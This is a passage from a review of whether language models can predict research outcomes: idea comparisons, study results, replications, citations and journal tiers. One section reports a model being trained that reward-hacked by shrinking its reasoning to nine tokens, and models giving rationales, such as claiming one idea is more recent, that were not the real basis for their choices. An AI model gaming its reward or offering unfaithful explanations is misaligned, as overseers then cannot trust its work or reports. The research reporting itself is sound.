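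The newer idea won in 482 of the 869 test pairs, the older one won in 185, and the two came from the same year in the other 202. A rule that always picks the newer idea, and guesses when the years are the same, would be right on 67 percent of pairs, which is higher than GPT-5's accuracy. The descriptions leave out the dates, but a model can often infer them from the techniques.

Qwen3 learned more than the rule of picking the newer idea, because it was right on 69.7 percent of the pairs that the older idea won, where that rule is always wrong. But it was right on 84.9 percent of the pairs that the newer idea won, so it seems to favor newer ideas. Mule and colleagues attribute such gaps to imbalances in the data and note that recent ideas are often stronger. When both ideas came from the same year, accuracy fell to 65.4 percent. That figure is the most relevant for someone choosing between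 two current ideas, because neither benefits from years of progress that the other lacks.

Mule and colleagues also tested their models on data from outside the main dataset. In the table, the first column of scores is for the version of Qwen3 that answers directly, and the second is for a version trained to reason before answering.

| Test | Pairs | Direct answer | With reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
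| Main test | 869 | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Pairs from Wen and colleagues | 1,750 | 63.4% | 61.8% | – |
| Fields outside NLP, 2024 or later | 705 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 46.0% |
| The 2025 part of that test | 52 | 53.8% | 57.7% | 48.1% |

The pairs from Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the skill transfers, because they were made in a different way and none of the ideas were in Mule and colleagues' training data. The best of five trained versions scored 67.5 percent. Mule and colleagues compare this with GPT-4.1's 51.4 percent before fine-tuning, but its 77 percent after fine-tuning is the fairer comparison for a trained model. A preference for newer methods probably also raises scores on both datasets, which may account for some of the transfer.

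The results on newer work from other fields are much less encouraging. They are well above the 13 percent that the untrained Qwen3 gets with reasoning, but guessing at random and keeping the same pick in both orders would get 50 percent. If the reasoning version was consistent on 85 percent of pairs, it was right on 57 percent of those, so it may have some skill. The drop from the main test can't be attributed to the later dates alone, because this test also changes the field and includes pairs with very similar scores. On the 52 pairs from 2025, the reasoning version got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, a difference too small to mean much.

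### Training a model to explain its choice

A judge that gives reasons would be more useful to researchers because they could check them. Mule and colleagues tried to train such a judge with reinforcement learning. It gained 3 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, and it could gain or lose up to one more point depending on whether it used the required format. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning made sense.

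When Mule and colleagues applied this to Qwen3 directly, the model learned to skip the reasoning. After about 23,000 training steps, its outputs became very long and its rewards dropped. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the format and the answer, and the rewards recovered. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted. When the researchers penalized short responses, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before answering.

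Training worked better when it began with examples of reasoning. For 170 training pairs, the papers included explanations of why one method beat the other. Mule and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on these explanations before reinforcement learning, and the model then wrote coherent reasons and scored 71.4 percent. A model that started from a much larger set of explanations written by GPT-5 scored 68.9 percent.

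A model's reasons can be coherent without being the real basis for its prediction. A version trained with another reinforcement-learning algorithm also scored 71.4 percent, but it sometimes justified its choice by saying that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose between a sound study design and one with a flaw added, finds that models can write persuasive rationales even when they choose the worse design. Models that answered directly were more accurate than those that reasoned, both here and in Wen and colleagues' study, so for now anyone who wants an explanation from these judges has to accept somewhat less accurate predictions on the main tests.

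### What published comparisons leave out

Even a judge that predicts published results perfectly may be wrong about which method is better, because authors may tune their own method more carefully than competing methods. Wen and colleagues' annotators removed visibly unfair comparisons, but authors rarely report how long they spent tuning each method.

Leaderboards reduce this problem because a method's score can come from the people who wanted it to do well. But entries from different papers can differ in model size, training data and computing budget. A judge trained on leaderboards may learn to recognize ideas that well-funded teams tried on large models, and would then credit those ideas with gains that came from the larger budget.

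Selective labels are a bigger problem for research taste, since most failed ideas never reach a paper or a leaderboard. Suppose the new method wins 80 percent of published comparisons, but only 30 percent of the new ideas that people try would beat the existing method. If an idea's description is twice as typical of winners as of losers, its chance of winning would be 89 percent based on the published record, but its real chance is 46 percent. A judge trained on that record would pick the new idea even though the existing method is slightly more likely to win.

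If this bias affects all new ideas equally, the judge can still rank them correctly, so it could help a lab choose which three of sixteen ideas to try first. It would be much less reliable for deciding whether any of them is worth trying. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that language models in general inherit this optimism from the scientific literature and that records of failures would correct it. It proposes a test in which models estimate the chances of success for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from what was known at the start, but it gives only the expected result.

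Wen and colleagues addressed the missing failures by testing their judge on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, about half of them generated by AI. Each pair matched a new idea with the existing method it was meant to beat. The judge was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6 percent). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The strength of the result also depends on how many of the new ideas won. If only 12 did, always picking the existing method would have scored the same.

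This test is the closest to how a lab would use such a judge, and the result is encouraging but far too small to settle the matter. It also shares a weakness with the rest of the data, because the descriptions come from write-ups finished after the experiments. By then, researchers have usually fixed what didn't work, dropped parts that didn't help and settled on the details. A proposal written before the first experiment is vaguer and may contain an unnoticed mistake. The instruction to leave out results removes the scores from the description, but not what the researchers learned while getting them.

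The effect of hindsight could be measured by collecting proposals written before the work starts, such as grant applications or internal project plans, and comparing the judge's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the final descriptions. If accuracy is much lower on the proposals, part of the judge's skill comes from information that a researcher would not have when choosing a method.

### Predicting how hard a benchmark will be

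Models can also predict published results without comparing an author's method with its rivals. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what GPT-4 or GPT-4o would score on a benchmark, given only a description of the task and the test conditions. They collected 2,290 such scores from papers and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. These predictions are useful for experiment design, since a benchmark on which every model scores 98 percent reveals little about how the models differ.

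On results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the average score. That is still a large error. If GPT-5 predicts 60, the real score could easily be 45 or 75, which might be the difference between a useful benchmark and one that is too hard. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder, especially when the real scores were far apart.

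Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average, and GPT-5 did better than the students. Park and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because it was so small.

They took more care than most to rule out leakage. An audit found that GPT-5's ordinary web search made about 70 percent of the papers containing the answers identifiable, so they built a search tool that excluded those papers. They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers before outside search engines had indexed the papers. Its predictions were off by 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, about the same as on older results, so memory of published scores can't explain much of its accuracy.

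GPT-5 also responded sensibly to changes in the task. Park and colleagues rewrote 50 descriptions to vary the number of answer options from 2 to 20, and for all 50, GPT-5's predicted scores tended to fall as the number of options rose. They didn't build the altered benchmarks, so they can't say whether the predicted drops were the right size. They also acknowledge that hindsight is a problem, because descriptions drawn from completed papers are not equivalent to early proposals.

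### Testing theories on later papers

Drawing the right conclusions from results often means finding a general rule that explains many of them. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find such rules. Its system, Theorizer, reads up to 100 papers on a question and proposes theories, each with one or two laws, such as a claim that one factor increases another under certain conditions. It produced 2,856 theories about AI and language processing.

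To see whether the laws held up, Jansen and colleagues used papers from the six months after the last ones that Theorizer could read. A language model turned each law into about five specific predictions, searched for papers that had tested them, and judged whether the results supported or contradicted each prediction. Precision is the share of the relevant results that support the prediction:

precision = supporting papers / (supporting papers + contradicting papers)

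They averaged this over the predictions that at least one paper had tested. Some of the theories came from Theorizer, and others came from the same model working from memory. In each case, the instructions emphasized either accuracy or novelty.

| | Precision | Laws with at least one relevant paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate laws, from memory | 0.88 | 45% |
| Accurate laws, with papers | 0.90 | 51% |
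| Novel laws, from memory | 0.34 | 4% |
| Novel laws, with papers | 0.61 | 16% |

Reading papers made hardly any difference to the precision of the accuracy-focused laws. Many of these may be safe generalizations that a model has already learned in training, and a law can be right 90 percent of the time without being worth stating. Reading papers appeared to help a lot with the novel laws, although only 34 of the laws from memory had evidence to score them against, compared with 121 of the laws based on papers. The model was also overconfident about its novel laws, giving those from memory a 67 percent chance of being true and those based on papers 76 percent.

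Publication bias probably raises all four precision figures. Suppose 50 of 100 experiments support a law and 50 contradict it, and researchers publish every supporting result but only a quarter of the contradicting ones. The law then gets a precision of 0.80 even though it fails half the time. Jansen and colleagues mention this bias as a limitation, along with the small number of papers that test any particular prediction.

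For most of the novel laws, no relevant result appeared within six months. A longer wait would produce more tests, but researchers will mostly test the laws they already find plausible or interesting. A reward based on later papers would therefore give a model little feedback on its most original theories. Jansen and colleagues suggest that automated experiments could eventually provide some of the missing tests, but they cite an earlier system in which only 30 percent of the discoveries passed an expert's code review and replication.

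## Predicting study results and replications in other sciences

Results take longer outside machine learning. A neuroscience or economics study can take months or years, and replicating it may take as long again. But many researchers in these fields publish a plan before they collect data, so a model can read a description written without hindsight. Social scientists have also been forecasting each other's results for over a decade, so a model's predictions can be compared with theirs.

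### Choosing between a real and an altered abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces the neuroscience benchmark BrainBench. Its 200 main questions use 2023 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each question, a neuroscientist wrote a second version of the abstract that changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods. The test-taker must pick the real abstract, so guessing scores 50 percent.

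Luo and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the one with lower perplexity as its answer. Fifteen models averaged 81.4 percent accuracy, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a question raised the human average to 66.2 percent.

Luo and colleagues checked for leakage in several ways. If a text is hard to compress but has low perplexity, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts did not. Models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. In the most convincing check, a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test abstracts and all preprints, still beat the experts.

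These checks do not remove hindsight. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and usually choose background that leads up to it. The altered version keeps that background, so a reader can sometimes tell which result it was written for. Models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that models combine the methods and background with the findings, but hints in the background could also explain it. Also, only one of the two versions has been edited, and the edits may sound slightly unnatural.

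*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also score highly on BrainBench. A model can apparently learn the associations it needs without reading an argument in the right order. Those associations may still help with forecasting, but a high score is poor evidence that a model understands why an experiment turned out as it did.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised its score by 3 percentage points, or about six questions. The training was ordinary next-word prediction without labeled outcomes, so the gain is weak evidence of how much a model could improve from training on results.

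### Predicting results without two options

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all drawn from papers published after March 2025. Some are multiple-choice. Others require a number or a description of the result, which is closer to planning an experiment, where researchers aren't given two possible results to choose from. Models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human experts about 20 percent. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old, so current models may do better.

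The experts knew which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable. The models were about 20 percent accurate regardless of how predictable they rated a question. This is a serious weakness for choosing experiments, because a researcher who wants to skip those with foreseeable results has to know which ones they are.

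Writing the questions took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question. That doesn't include the experiments, which other people had already paid for. At that price, a training set as large as Wen and colleagues' 6,000 pairs would cost about $5 million.

### Simulating people in survey experiments

In a survey experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, and the difference between their average answers is the treatment effect. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 such experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in the United States. The researchers had GPT-4 play the part of many different respondents, with and without the message, and compared the simulated answers rather than asking it for the effects directly.

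The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's cut-off date, so leakage can't explain most of it. On a second set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

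GPT-4 also predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. Correlations don't reveal this error, because doubling every prediction leaves them unchanged. The error does no harm when a researcher only wants to know which of ten messages works best. But the number of participants a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit a quarter of the people they need. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

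Results from other kinds of experiments are less even. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 economics experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from well-known papers, so models may have memorized some of the results. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments. The simulations reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. This gap matters because competing theories often agree about a main effect but differ about when it should disappear.

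Models can also train on past experiments of this kind. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, its simulated answers matched the distribution of real answers 26 percent better than before fine-tuning. Each experiment provides thousands of training examples, but they all share one design, so the dataset contains only 210 designs. Matching the distribution is also easier than predicting the effect. If a message moves opinion by a tenth of a standard deviation, a model can reproduce the spread of answers in both groups almost perfectly and still get the direction of the change wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

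### Forecasts from plans written in advance

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the test with the least room for hindsight. The models read public plans that economists had registered for their studies, and Vivalt compared the forecasts with results released in 2026, after each model's cut-off date. The questions came from the plans alone. For example, if an economist planned to measure how a new pricing scheme changes the share of visitors who buy something, the model had to predict the change in percentage points.

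The plans for 39 papers produced 14,103 questions, but only 5,307 matched a result in the papers. After Vivalt removed results that couldn't be put on a common scale or didn't fit the question well, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The common scale is the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, so an effect on income can be compared with one on test scores.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. The table gives mean squared errors, which penalize large misses more heavily.

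| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

The last column corrects for the noise in the studies themselves. A study with a limited number of participants misses the true effect by a random amount, and the square of its standard error (SE) says how large that miss is on average. Vivalt therefore subtracts it from each squared error:

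corrected error = (forecast − reported effect)² − SE²

The correction is possible only for the 538 effects with a known standard error. On those, Astra's uncorrected error was 0.0236, and about 39 percent of it was noise that no forecaster could have predicted. After the correction, Astra's error was 55 percent lower than the average-effect forecast's.

The models were also reasonably good at judging their own uncertainty. They gave ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges did so 74.7 to 82.9 percent of the time. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. This is much better than Sehwag and colleagues found, but the fields differ, most of the models are newer, and Vivalt asked for numerical ranges instead of ratings.

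Leakage is hard to rule out entirely, since economists often present findings long before they release a paper. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures, gave the models no internet access and asked them to report any result they remembered. The models reported none for the 39 papers, although they recognized some results from papers Vivalt had already excluded. They also still beat the average-effect forecast when Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with those they had predicted best.

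The main gap in the evidence is that no economists forecast the same effects, so the models can't be compared with humans. The sample may also favor the models, since it contains only studies with detailed plans and reported outcomes.

### Why one replication is a noisy answer

A study's result may itself be wrong. A replication tests the same question with new data, while a reproduction repeats the original analysis on the original data.

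The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE, a program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 2019. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. It found that 49.3 percent of the papers replicated by the usual standard, which requires a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

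But a failed replication does not show that the original claim was false. The typical replication had 99.6 percent statistical power, meaning a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. If a true effect is only 40 percent as large as the original estimate, the chance of detecting it falls to about 45 percent.

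The label also depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original evidence toward its own replication. Definitions that require the two effects to be about the same size give lower rates because a real but smaller effect counts as a failure. An earlier project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), found that 36 percent of 100 psychology replications were statistically significant, while 47 percent of the original effects fell within the replications' confidence intervals.

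Sometimes it isn't clear what would count as the same study. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment on political behavior that used President Obama as a stimulus. A later team could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of the stimulus mattered.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, calculate how much one replication attempt should change our confidence in a finding. They start with a typical finding from experimental economics that has a p-value of 0.05 (the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no effect). The chance that its true effect is close to zero is 16 percent. A successful replication of the same size lowers this chance to 2 percent, but a failed one raises it only to 21 percent. So "replicated" is a fairly reliable label and "failed" is not, at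 least when the replication is no larger than the original. The label-noise formula for random flips assumes that both labels are wrong equally often, so it doesn't fit this case.

### Forecasts and markets by people

Researchers asked each other to predict replications long before language models could. In a prediction market, traders might buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if a study replicates, so a price of 70 cents can be read as a 70 percent chance. Dreber and colleagues tried this on psychology studies in 2015. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and eight failed to replicate. Traders predicted which ones very accurately, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

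The early projects were small. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled forecasts from four of them. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports that the pooled sample had 103 studies. Survey and market forecasts both correlated with the outcomes at above 0.5, and markets did slightly better.

SCORE tried to scale this up. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues (2026) used a market and a structured group discussion to collect forecasts for 3,000 papers, but could check the forecasts against only 37 independent, high-powered replications. The median accuracy was 73 percent for the market and 68 percent for the discussions. Both had an AUC of 0.76, meaning a claim that replicated got a higher score than one that didn't 76 percent of the time. With 37 outcomes,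 the standard error of the AUC is about 0.08, so these forecasters could be moderately good or very good.

Replication is an expensive way to check predictions, as the ratio of 3,000 forecasts to 37 outcomes shows. The paper by Tyner and colleagues has 292 authors and covers 164 completed replications, whose results appeared between eight and 17 years after the original papers. One response is to use forecasts to choose which studies to replicate. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, tested a market for doing this. Choosing studies this way saves money, but unless some are chosen at random, a model may get no outcomes for the kinds of study that traders find uninteresting.

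### Automated forecasts

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four large replication projects and looked for the variables that predict successful replication. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) made predictions from the text of papers. SCORE also included three automated systems, but Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that all three failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

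The likely reason is that, with few replications available, the teams designed their systems to predict what human experts thought about a claim, not whether it replicated. The systems matched the general distribution of expert opinion only modestly well. The experts' forecasts did contain useful information, but a system that imitates them imperfectly can reproduce their average optimism while losing the differences between their forecasts for individual claims.

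Such a system can look better than it is when tested on too few replications. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate the participants of 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. Their best model had an F1 score of 77 percent. If successful replications are the positive class, F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of actual successes that the model found, and always predicting success would score 78 percent.

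At least one automated forecaster has made the same predictions as that rule. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) studied markets that combine people with artificial traders. According to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, the purely artificial market predicted success for all 30 test claims, with prices between about 0.62 and 0.76.

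### A competition on unpublished replications

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Center for Open Science, 2025) describes the first round of a public competition that tested automated forecasts under stricter conditions. Ten teams received several hundred earlier replication outcomes for training, then had to estimate the probability that each of 132 other claims would replicate. They could use language models or any other automated method. The test outcomes came from SCORE, which had not yet published them, so no model could have had access to them.

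The competition used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim replicates and 0.49 if it fails. A forecaster who knows nothing about the claims can score 0.25 by always answering 0.5.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
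| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team would have done better by answering 0.5 to everything, even though each was scored only on the best of up to three sets of predictions. The organizers then released the outcomes for training. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Round 2 Results* reports that all 15 teams beat the baseline in the second round. About 78 percent of the claims the teams rated highest replicated, compared with 33 percent of those rated lowest. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, a preprint, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and median accuracy from 51 to 63 percent. Always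 predicting replication would have been 55 percent accurate in the second round.

This seems to be evidence that late outcomes can teach a machine to judge research, even with only 132 additional examples, but the competition had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them. Seven of the 15 teams were new, the returning teams had had practice, and better language models had become available. If the examples did help a lot, it may be because they came from the same program as the new test claims, whereas the earlier training data came from other projects.

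The third round drew its claims from a different project, on health behavior. The best-rated fifth of claims still replicated more often than the worst-rated fifth (61 percent versus 29 percent), but many of the probabilities were too high. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Round 3 Results* (2026) suggests that teams may have expected the higher success rate of the earlier rounds. If so, their ability to rank claims carried over to new material better than their ability to assign probabilities. But with 41 claims, each fifth contains only about eight, so a few unusual studies could have produced the whole pattern.

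The organizers think a system would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be useful. The best automated forecasts are now about as good as earlier attempts to predict the same claims, or better, depending on the comparison.

### Research taste or weak statistics

A forecaster can predict replications well without knowing anything about the subject. Vu and Faridani predict the outcome using only the original p-value and an estimate of how large true effects tend to be in the field. Their forecasts had a lower average squared error than prediction markets, where researchers could use everything they knew about the study. The comparison covers only three replication projects, one of them with 21 studies, so the lead may not be large. But it suggests that replications are predictable largely because the original evidence varies in strength.

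In experimental economics, their model estimates that a finding with p = 0.05 has a 25 percent chance of succeeding in a replication of the same size. The chance rises to 40 percent at p = 0.01 and reaches 80 percent only below p = 0.00006. The competition gave teams the p-value of a claim when one was available but compared their scores only with those of a constant forecast and random numbers. A forecast based on the p-value would be a harder baseline, and a team that didn't beat it would have shown no judgment beyond reading the statistics.

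Learning to read the statistics is still worthwhile, because research taste includes drawing the right conclusions from results. A model that had learned how often weak results fail to replicate might repeat its experiments more often than Claude Fable 5.1 did on TasteVal. But replication covers only one kind of reliability. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that in another part of SCORE, independent analysts reanalyzed the original data from 100 papers, and 74 percent of their analyses led to the original conclusion. Across the program, the measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a model that predicts replication well may still fail to notice when a result depends on one questionable choice in the analysis.

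Replication is a much worse guide to which problems to choose. The finding that people remember a list of five words better than a list of fifty will reliably replicate, but another study of it would add little. A treatment for memory loss that has a 20 percent chance of working could be well worth testing. A model rewarded only when its findings replicate would choose the word-list study over the treatment. It would also learn to give up on important effects too early, because a study with 60 percent power misses a real effect four times in ten.

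Luo and colleagues note that people might see a result as incremental if a model had predicted it with high confidence. Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that only modestly changes what a forecaster already believed, and suggests working on questions where forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy decision. Well-calibrated models can help find questions with uncertain forecasts. Whether the answer would change a decision is a separate judgment, and neither a treatment effect nor a replication provides a label for it.

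Researchers could test how much subject knowledge helps predict replication by pairing claims with similar p-values and sample sizes, where one replicated and the other didn't. A model that picked the right one more than half the time would have to be using other information, such as whether the proposed mechanism is plausible. Tyner and colleagues' data contain 151 claims that replicated and 123 that didn't, so they allow at most 123 pairs without reusing a claim, and probably far fewer close matches. Even with all 123 pairs, a model would need to be right about 59 percent of the time to be distinguishable from guessing.

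## Citations, acceptance and later publications as the measure of success

A replication can show that a finding is real, but not that anyone needed it. Researchers judge that, mostly without meaning to, by choosing which papers to cite, which to accept at conferences and journals, and which ideas to use in their own work. These choices come closer to measuring strategic taste than a benchmark score does, but they are still proxy labels because they record attention. Databases already hold them for millions of papers.

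### Training a judge on citation counts

Tong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their citation judge compares two papers using only their titles, abstracts and dates. They built 720,341 training pairs from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024, matching papers by subfield and date. In each pair, the more-cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and 30 percent. Physics supplies 83 percent of the pairs and computer science about 10 percent.

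The test pairs have larger gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50 percent. The scores below use order-swapped scoring.

| Judge | Main test (1,000 pairs) | Papers from 2025 (904 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, no citation training | 81.6% | – |

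The trained 30B model beat GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs, less than one standard error. So training brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a frontier model, but there is no good evidence that it surpassed that level. GPT-5.4 was better on computer science (87.5 against 83.5 percent) and worse on mathematics and physics. GPT-5.4 may also have memorized some of the papers and how well known they became.

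The test on 2025 papers reduces that problem, and the gains persisted on papers that appeared after the underlying models were released. But the test isn't quite a forecast. Tong and colleagues used an archive that runs to December 2025, so the citation counts for their 2023 and 2024 papers probably include citations from 2025. A judge trained on those counts would have learned which topics were attracting attention in the test year, which somebody choosing a project in January 2025 couldn't have known.

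Some of what the judge learned carries over to other fields. A 30B judge trained only on computer science pairs scored 70.9 percent on physics, compared with 64.4 percent before training and 81.2 percent for a judge trained on every field. Training on computer science alone therefore gave less than half the improvement in physics that training on every field gave.

### Why TastyBench found the opposite

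*TastyBench*, from late 2025, seems to contradict these results. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gained citations over its first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the papers two at a time, and each model's choices were turned into a ranking. None of these rankings came close to the one based on citations. Telling the models that only citation velocity mattered, instead of just asking which project to pursue, didn't help.

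The most obvious difference is how much the papers varied. *TastyBench* kept only papers that proposed better training algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. Tong and colleagues match papers by subfield, and a subfield such as computational linguistics covers topics as different as chatbot training and sentiment dictionaries for Amharic. In one of their examples, the judge correctly prefers a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms are likely to stay useful for longer. That reason can't help a judge choose between *TastyBench*'s 38 papers, because they are all about algorithms.

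A forecaster's score can also vary widely with the size of the citation gaps between the papers being compared. *TastyBench* includes papers with nearly equal citation rates and excludes any with fewer than 20 citations. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Ai2's dataset of AI papers, tested predictions of a paper's citations in its first 12 months. The best method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the real counts. If predictions and citations both follow bell curves on a suitable scale, a forecaster this good picks the more cited paper in about 68 percent of random pairs, and in about 82 percent of pairs whose citations are two standard deviations apart on that scale.

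The studies also gave the models different amounts of information. In *TastyBench*, another model reduced each abstract to a paragraph about the core idea, without the results, whereas Tong and colleagues provided the whole abstract. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, did not help much. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when given full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results.

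Finally, with 38 papers, an unrelated ranking would often produce a correlation as large as 0.3, positive or negative. A model with modest skill could easily have appeared to have none. The developers also had no human baseline, so the result can't show that models are worse at this than researchers.

### From judging ideas to writing them

Tong and colleagues used the 4B judge to train models that propose follow-up research. Each idea's reward was the share of rival ideas it beat in the judge's comparisons. After training, the 30B model's ideas beat the same model's ideas from before this training on 81.5 percent of 200 papers. They also won 61 percent of comparisons with GPT-5.2's ideas and 43 percent with Gemini 3 Pro's.

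Three language models decided all of these contests by majority vote. Tong and colleagues didn't carry out any of the ideas, and they acknowledge that the ratings may not reflect the ideas' real potential. Si and colleagues' study of ideas before and after execution gives a reason for caution, since even expert reviewers had overrated untested AI-generated ideas.

Citation data also accounts for only a minority of the gain. As a control, Tong and colleagues trained the same idea model using the 4B judge without its citation training. The resulting model beat the original model 73.0 percent of the time. An even match would be 50 percent, so the untrained judge produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. On papers from after the training period, it produced 20.5 of 33. Most of what the idea model learned, then, was to write ideas that language models prefer. The citation data added to the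 improvement, but a comparison judged by language models can't show whether it made the research ideas better or just more persuasive.

### Journal tiers as the answer key

Citations take time to arrive, so reviewers don't have them when they decide whether to accept a paper. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) therefore measures success by the journal that accepted the paper. Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. A model reads a short pitch with the research question and theoretical framing, but no methods, results or names, and predicts the journal's tier. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

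The best model in each field, after fine-tuning on a few thousand of the field's past papers, scored between 55.0 percent (public administration) and 85.5 percent (psychology). In management, Gong and colleagues also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge pitches. Their majority vote was right on 41.6 percent of the pitches that had a clear winner, while the best fine-tuned model got 59.2 percent and 11 frontier models averaged 31.1 percent.

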